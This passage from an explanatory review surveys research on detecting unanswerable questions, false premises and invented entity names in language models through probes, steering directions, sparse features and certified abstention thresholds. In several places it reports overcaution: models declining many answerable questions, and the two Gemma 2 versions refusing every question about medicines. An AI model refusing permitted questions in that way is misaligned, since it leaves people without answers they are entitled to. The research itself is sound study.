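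When the researchers reduced the last-layer states to three dimensions, the unanswerable questions that a model had answered formed a separate group between the answerable questions and the unanswerable ones that the model had declined. The model seemed close to declining in many of these cases, because its lower-ranked candidate replies often included one that called the question unanswerable.

To test whether the signal affects what the model writes, Slobodkin and colleagues altered the 20-billion-parameter model's hidden state just enough that no linear classifier could recover answerability from it. On SQuAD 2.0, the F1 of the model's own abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2. The share of answerable questions that it answered exactly right also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the edit did some general damage but affected abstention more.

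### Computing an answerability direction

A logistic regression can use any coordinate that helps separate its training examples, including ones that reflect quirks of the dataset. Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (published at EACL 2026), tried a simpler method that they hoped would work better on new datasets. It computes each candidate direction from two averages, then chooses among the candidates by their effect on the model's behaviour.

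The method starts with $N$ answerable and $M$ unanswerable questions, each with its passage. Let $h_{\ell,p}^{(i)}$ be the hidden state for question $i$ at layer $\ell$ and token position $p$. The candidate direction for that layer and position is the average over the unanswerable questions minus the average over the answerable ones:

$$v_{\ell,p} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} h_{\ell,p}^{(j)} - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\ell,p}^{(i)}$$

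If hidden states had only two coordinates, the answerable questions might average (1, 2) and the unanswerable ones (3, 3), which would give a direction of (2, 1). Lavi and colleagues considered the positions of the formatting tokens between the user's prompt and the model's reply. At those positions, the model has processed the whole passage and question but has not started to answer.

This produces one candidate for every combination of layer and position. To choose among them, Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the model's hidden state at the matching layer and position, $\tilde{h}_{\ell,p} = h_{\ell,p} + v_{\ell,p}$, and let the model continue from there. The prompt told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage did not contain the answer, so they measured how much more likely the first token of that word became. For $K$ validation questions, the steering score is

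$$\psi_{\text{steer}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[\log p_{\text{un}}^{(i)} - \log\left(1 - p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}\right)\right]$$

where $p_{\text{un}}^{(i)}$ is the probability of the token "un" for question $i$ after the change. A probability of 0.2 contributes −1.4 to the average and a probability of 0.9 contributes 2.2. The candidate with the highest score becomes the answerability direction $v^*$. In Llama 3 8B it came from layer 16 of 32 for every dataset, and in Gemma 3 12B from layer 26 or 27 of 48.

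The score for a new question is the projection of its hidden state $h^*$, from the chosen layer and position, onto the direction after scaling it to length 1:

$$\phi_{\text{unans}} = h^* \cdot \hat{v}^*, \qquad \hat{v}^* = \frac{v^*}{\lVert v^* \rVert}$$

In the two-coordinate example, $\hat{v}^*$ is about (0.89, 0.45). The answerable average scores 1.8, the unanswerable average scores 4.0, and a new question at (2.5, 2) scores 3.1.

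Finally, the detector needs a threshold. If $\text{TPR}$ is the share of unanswerable questions caught and $\text{FPR}$ is the over-rejection rate, Lavi and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised

$$\sqrt{(1 - \text{TPR})^2 + \text{FPR}^2}$$

on the validation questions. A threshold that catches 80% and wrongly rejects 15% has a value of 0.25, so it beats one that catches 90% and wrongly rejects 35%, at 0.36. This rule gives the two error rates equal weight. Where bad questions are rare, a developer would probably want a stricter threshold that rejects fewer sound ones.

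#### Pushing a model towards abstention

Lavi and colleagues also varied the strength of the intervention, adding $\alpha\hat{v}^*$ to the hidden state for $\alpha$ from −2 to 2. At $\alpha = 2$, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. At $\alpha = -2$, they abstained on 19.4% of unanswerable questions and 2.0% of answerable ones.

The direction therefore has a strong effect on abstention, but adding it to every question would make the system useless. This is unsurprising, because the steering score increases whenever a direction makes the model produce the word "unanswerable" on a validation question, even if that reply is wrong. To improve a system's answers, a developer would have to add the direction selectively, which requires a detector for unanswerable questions.

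### How well a direction works on other datasets

Lavi and colleagues tested their method on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions, MuSiQue and RepLiQA, a question set whose documents were written for it and are absent from the web. From each dataset they took 1,200 questions for computing directions, 800 for choosing one and setting the threshold, and 2,000 for testing, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The chosen direction had an F1 of 75.9% to 96.4% when tested on the dataset it came from. A logistic regression did a little better on average.

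The ranking reversed on unfamiliar datasets, where the direction did better than the logistic regression. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, the share of unanswerable questions caught fell by an average of 30.2% for the logistic regression and 7.4% for the direction.

That comparison leaves out over-rejection, which could be severe. The table gives results for two of the directions in Llama 3 8B. Each cell shows the share of unanswerable questions detected, followed by the share of answerable questions wrongly rejected.

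| Test set | SQuAD direction, original threshold | SQuAD direction, new threshold | MuSiQue direction, original threshold | MuSiQue direction, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 80% / 15% | – | 19% / 0% | 78% / 13% |
| RepLiQA | 91% / 7% | 92% / 9% | 37% / 0% | 91% / 9% |
| Natural Questions | 85% / 33% | 79% / 24% | 28% / 3% | 75% / 21% |
| MuSiQue | 98% / 84% | 77% / 23% | 78% / 24% | – |

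With its original threshold, the SQuAD direction flags nearly all of MuSiQue's unanswerable questions, but also 84% of the answerable ones. The MuSiQue direction instead misses most of SQuAD's unanswerable questions. In both cases, the scores still separate the two classes but have shifted up or down as a whole.

Setting a new threshold with the target dataset's 800 validation questions mostly fixes this. Averaged over both models and all changes of dataset, the recalibrated directions correctly rejected about 80% of unanswerable questions and wrongly rejected about 20% of answerable ones. The exception was Llama's direction from Natural Questions, which still rejected 71% of MuSiQue's answerable questions.

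Recalibration requires labelled questions from the new dataset, though fewer than training a new detector would. Before recalibration, the direction was significantly more accurate than the logistic regression classifier in 7 of 12 changes of dataset for each model. After recalibration, this rose to 11 of 12 for Llama and 10 of 12 for Gemma. However, Lavi and colleagues did not recalibrate the classifier, which might also have improved.

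The researchers examined 100 of the direction's errors by hand, half from SQuAD 2.0 and half from Natural Questions. They attributed 53 to the direction itself and 26 to wrong labels. The rest involved odd grammar, a missing document title or an answer that the passage did not clearly connect to the question. One of the wrong labels marked a question about where the ileum is in the body as unanswerable, although the passage described the ileum as the last part of the small intestine. The 26% is higher than the rate of wrong labels in the datasets as a whole, because a good detector's correct classifications count as errors when the label is wrong.

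#### Sparse features

A hidden state mixes many kinds of information across the same coordinates. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites the hidden state as a combination of features from a large dictionary, with only a few active at a time. Researchers hope each feature corresponds to one concept. If one feature meant "this question has no answer", it might identify unanswerable questions in any dataset.

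Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for such a feature in Gemma 2, using dictionaries of about 131,000 features. They chose the features that best separated answerable from unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0. The best single feature was about 80% accurate there, compared with about 90% for a linear probe on the full hidden state.

They then tested both on other kinds of unanswerable question. In one set, the prompt defined two variables and asked for a result that depended on a third. Another set asked for the age of either a celebrity, such as Gerard Butler, or someone called Tania Scott. Some SQuAD features and the linear probe did well on the equations. A few features also worked on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly. The features did poorly on a set of yes-or-no questions about passages. Combining several features improved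 accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other sets.

Gemma 2's dictionaries contained features that worked for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but a search based on SQuAD did not select them. These results fit a model with several signals for different kinds of unanswerable question better than a model with one signal for all of them. A developer using sparse features therefore still needs labelled examples of the right kind to find the right feature.

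### False premises and the role of vocabulary

In their main tests, Lavi and colleagues gave the model a passage with every question and prompted it to check whether the passage contained the answer. False-premise questions usually come with neither a passage nor such an instruction, so they also tried the same directions on SelfAware, where many of the unanswerable questions are philosophical, and on CREPE, the false-premise questions from Reddit.

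| Source of the direction | SelfAware, original threshold | SelfAware, new threshold | CREPE, original threshold | CREPE, new threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 56.7 | 74.5 | 46.0 | 61.9 |
| RepLiQA | 54.1 | 78.7 | 36.9 | 61.2 |
| Natural Questions | 56.7 | 74.3 | 42.7 | 60.4 |
| MuSiQue | 46.0 | 71.3 | 35.6 | 59.1 |

If these F1 scores are averages over two classes of equal size, as in the main tests, random guessing would score about 50 and flagging every question would score 33. The directions transferred fairly well to SelfAware with a new threshold. On CREPE, they scored only about 10 points above random guessing.

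Wagner trained probes directly on both datasets, using the hidden state of the last token in the prompt. The models were the same five whose confidence scores had been close to useless on CREPE. The AUROCs were as follows.

| | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfAware, logistic regression | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| CREPE, logistic regression | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
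| CREPE, difference of means | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| CREPE, trained on SelfAware | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.70 |

Detection from hidden states was nearly perfect on SelfAware but moderate on CREPE. The bag-of-words classifier's score dropped by about as much, so much of the SelfAware score probably comes from vocabulary and subject, which hidden states also encode.

Vocabulary may not explain the whole drop. Detecting a false premise in CREPE often requires knowing a particular fact, such as that power plants do not store current. A small model may not have learned that fact, in which case no probe can recover it. CREPE's ambiguous labels also limit the score of even a perfect detector.

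The last row of the table is the best evidence for a signal beyond vocabulary. The probe trained on SelfAware, which covers few of CREPE's subjects, still did better than chance on CREPE. Lavi's results are consistent with this. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, an F1 of 59 to 62 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 to 0.67. But the shared signal is modest, and it could partly reflect something other than answerability, such as how vague a question is.

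Difference of means did better than logistic regression on CREPE in every model. This may be because each probe had thousands of coordinates to weigh and only a few hundred training questions, so a flexible classifier could easily overfit.

If scores again follow bell curves, the probe, with an AUROC of 0.76, would catch about 26% of false premises while rejecting 5% of sound questions, and about 56% while rejecting 20%. Asking the models directly about the premise, with an AUROC of about 0.66, would catch 14% and 40% at the same two rejection rates. The probe is clearly better, but at the 5% rate, which users might accept, it would still miss most false premises.

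#### Tests with fixed wording

Wagner also trained a probe on SelfAware and tested it on simple factual questions about real and invented countries, which share little vocabulary with philosophy. Its AUROC was 0.76, and a probe trained on the country questions scored 0.64 on SelfAware. Wagner ran these tests only on Gemma.

Another test changed only the country named in the questions, from a prominent one to an obscure one such as Comoros. A detector using 16 sparse features of Gemma separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.93 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for the uncertainty in the model's output. But these questions have answers. The features indicate that the model probably doesn't know the country well, which helps predict errors but is different from recognising a question that nobody should answer.

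### Separate thresholds for unanswerable questions and wrong answers

On SelfAware, confidence grouped the questions a model answered wrongly with the unanswerable ones, but the probe grouped them with the questions it answered correctly. In Gemma, the probe's average score was 0.90 for correctly answered questions, 0.86 for wrongly answered ones and −0.90 for unanswerable ones.

This could have been a side effect of training, since correctly and wrongly answered questions both had the label "answerable". Wagner checked by removing the wrongly answered questions from the training set. The new probes still separated wrongly answered questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98, but from correctly answered ones with an AUROC of only 0.60 to 0.70.

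A system can therefore use two thresholds. Let $s_A(x)$ be the answerability score of question $x$, with higher meaning more answerable, and let $s_C(x)$ be the confidence in the answer. The system gives its answer only if

$$s_A(x) \ge \tau_A \quad \text{and} \quad s_C(x) \ge \tau_C$$

and otherwise abstains. Wagner chose the thresholds $\tau_A$ and $\tau_C$ to keep as many correct answers as possible within the same limits as for confidence alone (15% of unanswerable questions and half of wrong answers).

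#### How the certificates work

Thresholds that meet these limits on the questions used to choose them may fail on new ones. Wagner therefore fixed the thresholds and tested them on a separate set of questions. Suppose that the system lets through $k$ of $n$ unanswerable questions in this set. The upper bound on its true rate is the value of $p$ for which

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

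If the true rate were higher than the bound, a result as good as the observed one would have less than a 5% chance. When $k = 0$, the equation simplifies to $p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$, so letting through none of 41 questions gives a bound of 7%. A second bound covers wrong answers. The policy is certified if both bounds are within their limits. The chance that at least one bound is too low is at most 10%.

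In Llama 3.1 8B, the two-threshold policy let through 0 of 41 unanswerable questions and 3 of 18 wrong answers. The upper bounds on these two rates were 7% and 38%, so the policy qualified for a certificate. Wagner then measured coverage of correct answers on a third set of questions, of which the model had answered only 16 correctly.

| Policy, Llama 3.1 8B | Correct answers kept | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
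| Confidence threshold only | 5 of 16 | 0.31 |
| Answerability threshold only | 7 of 16 | 0.44 |
| Both thresholds | 12 of 16 | 0.75 |
| One score learned from both signals | 13 of 16 | 0.81 |

All four policies received certificates in this model. The gain from adding answerability is large, but 16 questions are too few to measure it well. The 95% confidence interval is about 0.48 to 0.93 for 12 out of 16, and about 0.11 to 0.59 for 5 out of 16. When Wagner repeated the whole procedure with 100 random divisions of the data, the two-threshold policy received a certificate in 68 of them and its coverage averaged 0.59, so the 0.75 came from a fairly favourable division.

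The policy received no certificate on three of the other four models. On the fourth, Qwen2.5 14B, it received one with a coverage of 0.47. Wagner writes that it was the only policy to succeed on that model, but his detailed results also list a certificate for the answerability threshold alone, at a coverage of 0.35.

The single learned score kept slightly more correct answers in Llama, and it was certified in Gemma, where the two thresholds were not. Wagner argues for two thresholds because they let an operator trace each kind of error to its own signal. This matters if one kind does more harm than the other, for example if inventing an answer to an unanswerable question is worse than getting a date wrong.

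All these certificates are for SelfAware, where vocabulary alone identifies many of the unanswerable questions, so they are weak evidence about false premises that resemble ordinary questions. For CREPE, Wagner used only an answerability threshold, because its questions need long explanations that are hard to mark as right or wrong. The aim was to answer at most 15% of false-premise questions. Four of the five models received a certificate, and on the final test they answered 7% to 9% of the false-premise questions but only 9% to 25% of the sound ones. A probe this weak may be more useful for deciding when to prompt a model to check the premise than for deciding when to abstain.

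### Why a model may answer despite the signal

A model may fail to abstain even when its hidden states mark a question as unanswerable, possibly because nothing in its training connected that signal to abstaining. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, tested this in eleven models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. They used impossible questions about mathematics and code, such as one asking for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined.

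Their probe is a variant of difference of means. It first removes from each hidden state the 100 directions in which answerable questions vary most, because those mainly reflect topic and format. It then computes the difference between the average remaining states for impossible and answerable questions. This direction separated the two groups with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.91 without the removal step. It worked about as well in models that had not yet been instruction-trained, so the signal seems to come from the initial training on text.

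Chat models also have a direction that controls refusal of harmful requests. Du and Hu found that it was almost perpendicular to the direction for impossible questions (the average cosine was 0.087, or about 85 degrees). They conclude that the models detect impossible questions but that the refusal mechanism does not respond to their impossibility. The angle by itself is weak evidence, because unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular. It does suggest that training a model to refuse harmful requests would not automatically teach it to reject impossible ones.

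Steering gave more direct evidence. In Mistral-7B, adding the direction made the model treat valid questions as invalid, and subtracting it made the model answer impossible questions that it had previously challenged. These effects were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those of a random direction. A language model did most of the labelling of replies, and humans reviewed only part of it. Other models responded less consistently, and strong steering often made their text incoherent.

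The results apply less clearly to other unanswerable questions. On matched pairs from SQuAD 2.0, adding the direction changed replies more often than a random push did, by 4 to 24 percentage points. When Du and Hu applied the mathematics and code directions to FalseQA without retraining, the AUROC ranged from 0.59 to 0.90. FalseQA's premises are absurd, so the directions would probably transfer less well to the uranium question.

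A signal that a probe can detect may also have no effect on the answer. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the study of falsehoods in Minerva-7B, a probe predicted truth from layer 10 with 77% accuracy, but removing the probe's direction during generation restored no correct answers. Removing the direction associated with the false word, in layers 19 to 29, restored 11 of 25. The two interventions also differed in other ways, so the comparison isn't clean, but it shows why a high probe score does not establish that the model uses the information. The more successful intervention also requires knowing which word is false.

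#### A few attention heads

Another explanation is that the false part of a question interferes with the model's recall of the truth. In *Whispers that Shake Foundations*, Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2024) looked for the source of this interference among attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. They took facts that the model had already stated correctly and asked questions that got a detail wrong, such as why Einstein won the 1920 Nobel Prize in Physics (he won the 1921 prize). Llama 2 13B answered 24.3% of one set of these questions correctly, although it had answered all the direct questions about the same facts correctly.

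To measure a head's influence, the researchers ran the model three times. The first run used the original question, and the second replaced the false detail with a placeholder such as "XX". The third used the original question again, but with one head's output copied from the second run and all the other heads fixed at their values from the first. After each question, the model had to complete a sentence stating the true fact. If $P(O)$ is its score for the correct completion in the first run and $P'(O)$ the score in the third, then the head's influence is

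$$E_{\text{head}} = P'(O) - P(O)$$

A large positive value means that the model recalls the fact better when that head does not carry information about the false detail.

A small number of heads, mostly in the first half of the network, had far more influence than the rest. Limiting about 1% of the heads during generation (about ten of the 1,024 in Llama 2 7B) raised accuracy by nearly 20%. This method reduces errors but does not identify which questions have a false premise. Finding the heads required questions whose false detail was already known, and those questions came from templates about films and prizes.

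Yuan and colleagues also report that uncertainty predicted the larger model's errors on false-premise questions with an AUROC above 0.9, which seems to contradict the weak results for confidence on CREPE. But their best uncertainty score grouped all correct answers together and counted each incorrect answer separately. Computing it therefore requires knowing which answers are correct, information a deployed system would not have.

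Work on wrong answers in general gives less support to the idea that a few attention heads are responsible. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (2026) found a signal that was strongest in the middle layers and spread over many heads. No head at the same layer and position was useful in all three model families it compared. Errors caused by false premises may have a more local source than other errors, but the evidence comes from two sizes of one older model.

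### Labels, access and model size

A probe needs labelled examples that resemble the questions it will be used on. Slobodkin and colleagues trained each probe on 800 questions, and Lavi and colleagues used 2,000 from each dataset to compute a direction and set its threshold. Questions about a passage are relatively easy to label because an annotator can check the passage. Labelling false premises may take expert knowledge, and a developer would also need questions without false premises from the same users, so that the probe doesn't learn to detect subject or style instead.

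The developer also needs access to the model's hidden states. App developers cannot train a probe on Apple's on-device model, which doesn't expose even its token probabilities. A company that offers a closed model could train a probe on it, but outside researchers could not easily check how many sound questions the probe rejects.

Most of this research used small models. Du and Hu found that a strong signal for impossible mathematics and code questions persists in models of up to 70 billion parameters. For the natural false premises in CREPE, the largest model tested had 14 billion. Wagner found that the AUROC on CREPE rose only slightly between the 2-billion and 14-billion-parameter models, from 0.70 to 0.71 for logistic regression and from 0.74 to 0.78 for difference of means. The hidden states of larger models could still contain a stronger signal that a premise is false, because those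 models have learned more facts.

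## How models recognise names that do not exist

A detector for questions about invented entities may only need to check whether the model has learned anything about the name, rather than judge the whole question. But models have also learned little or nothing about millions of real people, villages and species, so an unfamiliar name is weak evidence that a thing does not exist.

### How researchers make up names

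Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced a benchmark called UnknownBench in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. For one part of it, they used an online fantasy name generator to name invented animals, foods, countries, medicines, sports and general nouns. They put these names into ordinary question templates, roughly 10 to 15 per category, and used real names in the same templates as a control. For example, this part includes both "What is the capital city of Eprurg?" and "What is the capital city of France?" It has 2,078 questions about invented things and 2,072 about real ones.

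Because the templates are the same, only the name itself might show that a question is unanswerable. A spell-checker would flag "Eprurg" but not "Iron Soy Jelly", an invented food whose name is three ordinary words. Models also use the parts of a name when they make up an answer. Claude 2 listed water, sugar, iron powder and soybean powder as the ingredients of Iron Soy Jelly. ChatGPT identified the "Arachuito" as the Brazilian wandering spider, presumably because the name begins like "arachnid".

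Another part of UnknownBench takes real Google queries and replaces one noun with an invented word, so that "What is the orange stuff on my sushi?" becomes "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?" GPT-4 declined 65% of the unanswerable questions in the whole benchmark and 12% of the answerable ones. These figures also include questions with absurd premises from FalseQA, so they do not measure how often GPT-4 accepted invented names.

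Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, used two methods that produce more plausible names. In the first, they swapped words between the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, then checked the results against a database of species and a list of about 250,000 medicines. One result was "Penapis lusitanica", which has the usual two-part form of a species name and ends in a real Latin word meaning "from Portugal". They made 2,000 such names in each of the four categories.

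For the second method, Bang and colleagues asked language models to invent businesses, events and products, such as a Hong Kong bookstore called Storyhouse. A model often recognises that a name it invented is not real, which would give it an unfair advantage in the test. They therefore had two models propose names and a third combine them, with the three models taking turns in these roles. They discarded any name that turned up in a web search, which left 1,950 names.

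Neither check proves that a thing does not exist. Biologists have named well over a million species, but the species database has only about 145,000 records, and a small bookstore may have no website. A random recombination will seldom match a real species, so these gaps probably affect few of the labels.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for the signal that distinguishes names a model recognises from names it doesn't. They collected about 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs from Wikidata and asked the model for facts about each one, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. They classed an entity as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the rest. Because the entities came from Wikidata, most of those classed as unknown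 are real.

They then used sparse autoencoders, described in the previous section, to search for features that were active on unknown names but not on known ones. They read each feature at the last token of the name, by which point the model has processed the whole name. If $f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}$ is the share of unknown entities of type $t$ on which feature $j$ is active, and $f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$ is the share for known ones, the feature's separation score is

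$$s_{j,t} = f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}$$

Ferrando and colleagues chose the feature with the highest minimum score across the four types. Suppose one feature scores 0.7 on players but only 0.2 on songs, and another scores 0.5 on all four types. They would choose the second, because it is more likely to respond to unfamiliarity in general. They found a feature for known entities in the same way, with the subtraction reversed. The best features of both kinds were in the middle layers.

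The unknown-entity feature in Gemma 2 2B also responded to altered versions of famous names, including "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The last two are encouraging because they contain only ordinary words and each differs from a real title by one word.

A simpler explanation is that the feature responds to any unexpected token. Ferrando and colleagues tested this on general web text and found almost no correlation between the feature's activity and how predictable the token was. But the feature was active on only about one token in 200, so any correlation across the whole text could only be small. The tokens that activated it tended to be less predictable than average, so surprise may be part of the explanation.

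#### What happens when researchers change the features

Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect a model's replies. They asked chat models 100 questions about unknown entities of each type and changed the hidden states as the models read the questions. Adding the unknown-entity feature made Gemma 2 2B decline to answer almost every time. It also made the model decline a question about a famous basketball player. When they edited the model's weights so that no component could write to this feature's direction, refusals fell sharply.

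Adding the known-entity feature had the opposite but weaker effect. Gemma normally declined to answer a question about "Wilson Brown", an invented player, but made up an answer once the researchers added the feature. Across all the questions, though, refusals fell only slightly. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding the feature did not reduce refusals at all.

These interventions were large, about twice the size of the hidden state, and the replies did not change smoothly with their strength. One question was where Leo Barnhorst, a real player unfamiliar to Gemma, was born. Without intervention, the model's answer was Berlin. A moderate intervention with the unknown-entity feature produced a reply that the model had no access to such information. A stronger one produced a reply calling him a professional soccer player, and even stronger ones led to misspellings of his name.

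The features also affected how the model recalls facts. When a model processes a name, early attention heads gather information about it at its last token. Later heads carry the relevant facts from that token to the end of the prompt, where the answer begins. For the basketball player Kawhi Leonard, these facts include "NBA", "Clippers" and "Raptors". These later heads attend more to known names than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity feature reduced this attention significantly more than adding nine out of ten random features did. In Gemma 2 9B, its effect exceeded that of only one of the ten, although the effect of the second-best unknown-entity feature exceeded that of nine.

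#### Declining by default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, investigated Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. According to a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they describe a circuit that works in three steps:

1. The model starts with a tendency to decline, as if every name were unfamiliar.
2. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known entity" features.
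3. Those features suppress the tendency to decline, and the model answers.

On this account, a question about Oudervelde would fail at the second step. Nothing would suppress the tendency to decline, so the model would respond that it has no information about the town.

Ferrando's results only partly fit the account in which refusal is the default and familiarity switches it off. If that account held, adding the known-entity feature should greatly reduce refusals, but it had little effect in Gemma and none in Llama. The unknown-entity feature had a much stronger effect, so in those models a signal of unfamiliarity seems to trigger the refusal. Both accounts could be right, since they describe different models and a known-entity feature might work partly by suppressing an unknown-entity one.

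In either case, declining probably depends on training after the initial training on text. Ferrando and colleagues found features that signal unfamiliar names using autoencoders trained on Gemma's base model, the version not yet turned into a chat assistant. The same features controlled refusals in the chat version, so later training seems to have connected an existing signal to declining. Llama 2 13B's chat version also declined more often than its base version on UnknownBench. The base version declined 7.1% of the unanswerable questions and 6.7% of the answerable ones, compared with 30.9% and 13.4% for the chat version.

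### When the name is familiar but the fact is not

A model can recognise a name without having learned the fact needed to answer a question about it. The review of Lindsey's paper gives the example of Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. His name may be familiar enough to activate the known-entity features and suppress the refusal. If the model has not learned the particular fact, it then has to answer with whatever seems plausible.

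A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *entity recognition feature steering in gemma 2 2b*, describes a similar case. When prompted in Arabic, Gemma confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai, and steering the entity features still worked even though the answer was wrong. The features apparently indicate that the model can recall something about the tower, whether or not it is true.

A familiar name can also belong to something that does not exist. Atlantis, which appeared in one of Du's matched pairs, is the subject of so many books that a model would probably recognise the name, although Atlantis has no currency to ask about.

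A system could check for a missing fact by reading a second signal after the whole question instead of after the name. Ferrando and colleagues looked for such a signal in a small chat model, Gemma 2B, using only questions that it had tried to answer. One feature separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.73, a moderate score comparable to those for answer confidence in the earlier section. In ordinary text, the feature was active on statements about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as "The cause of the fire remains under investigation". This signal would help more with Karpathy's missing fact than with an invented name.

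Asking the model whether it recognises a name is less useful. Ferrando and colleagues used the prompt "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", varying the name and the type of entity. Gemma leaned towards "yes" even for unknown entities, and steering the features changed this only slightly.

### Invented countries and obscure ones

The results of Wagner's experiments with countries seem to conflict on whether a model's output shows that a name is unfamiliar to it. Answer confidence separated invented countries from prominent real ones with an AUROC of 0.90. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that rejects 5% of the real countries would catch about 57% of the invented ones. That is more than twice the share of false premises that the best probes would catch on CREPE with the same rate of wrong rejections.

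When Wagner compared prominent countries with real but obscure ones instead, the output was almost useless.

| Relation | Model | Hidden states, AUROC | Output, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Gemma 2 2B | 0.98 | 0.55 |
| Languages | Gemma 2 2B | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Currencies | Gemma 2 2B | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Capitals | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Languages | Qwen2.5 3B | 0.87 | 0.45 |

The items in this second experiment came in groups of three. One paired a prominent country with the correct answer, one paired the same country with a wrong answer of the right type, and one named an obscure country such as Nauru or Comoros. The detector had to identify the obscure country. Output confidence was lower for invented countries than for prominent ones, but about the same for obscure and prominent ones.

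One possible reason is that the models assign high confidence to guesses about obscure countries. Another is that they have learned the correct answers. Even a small model may have learned that the capital of Comoros is Moroni. Before testing any model, Wagner chose the "unknown" countries from fixed lists and by how many Wikipedia editions and related sites cover them. He then counted any answer about these countries as an error, even a correct one. If Gemma has learned that the capital is Moroni, its high confidence is justified, and the hidden-state detector is flagging a question that the model could have answered.

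Wagner argues that the hidden-state signal reflects more than prominence, because it still had an AUROC of 0.96 on 30 groups in which the countries had similar populations. This is some evidence, but population is only a rough guide to how much people write about a country. The comparison also favours the hidden states because Wagner used labelled examples to choose Gemma's 16 sparse features and to train Qwen's probe, while the output score had no such training.

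The two experiments are not directly comparable, because they had different formats and neither compared invented countries with obscure real ones. If they were comparable, output confidence would be the better detector of invented names. It would flag invented countries but not prominent or obscure real ones, while the sparse features would also flag Comoros. Wagner also did not list the invented names, report how many he used or test his explanation that the model hesitates over them. The model might hesitate over names like "Eprurg" but not over names like "Oudervelde".

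### Which invented names get through

HalluLens provides better evidence about plausible names. Bang and colleagues asked 13 models to describe the invented things, using prompts such as "I'm curious about the animal Penapis lusitanica. What can you tell me?" Another language model, which agreed with human judges about 95% of the time, judged whether each reply treated the thing as real. The last column of the table comes from a separate HalluLens test, which uses short questions whose answers are on Wikipedia.

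| Model | Accepted recombined species and medicines | Accepted invented businesses, events and products | Declined Wikipedia questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20% | 7% | 83% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41% | 7% | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11% | 2% | 57% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67% | 15% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 48% | 11% | 16% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 19% | 4% |
| Mistral 7B | 95% | 78% | 8% |

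All 13 models accepted the recombined names more often than the others, although one passage in the paper mistakenly reverses the comparison. GPT-4o accepted about two-thirds of the recombined names but fewer than one-fifth of the others.

The real parts of a recombined name may explain the difference. Claude described the invented "Koponeniella brandegeei" as a flowering plant of the genus *Koponeniella*, native to Mexico. It could have taken the genus from the name itself. The second word honours T. S. Brandegee, who collected plants in Mexico, so Claude may have got the country from real species named after him. Claude added that it could not confidently say more, but its reply still treated the plant as real.

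The subjects also differ, so the method of making the names may not be the only cause. Most real species are obscure, and a model asked about one it has never encountered can often give a reasonable answer from the genus alone. But it can infer little from the name of an unfamiliar Hong Kong bookstore. A fairer test would apply both methods to the same subjects.

Whether a model accepts an invented name can depend greatly on the subject. The two versions of Gemma 2, whose figures are not in the table, accepted 59% and 61% of the recombined names overall, but they refused every question about an invented medicine because they refuse to discuss medicines at all. Each category had the same number of names, so they must have accepted about 80% of the invented animals, plants and bacteria.

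Some of the models with the best scores also declined many answerable questions. Llama 3.1 8B accepted few invented names, but it declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions. Llama 3.3 70B declined far fewer of those questions than Llama 3.1 70B, but accepted many more invented names. A high refusal rate does not guarantee good detection, though. Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B both declined 57% of the Wikipedia questions, but Claude 3 Sonnet accepted more than five times as many recombined names. Some of the refusals on Wikipedia questions were sensible, because the models often got the answer wrong when they tried.

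All 13 models date from 2024, so these rates may not apply to current systems. The more recent on-device audit does not settle this, because it mixed fabricated entities with other false premises.

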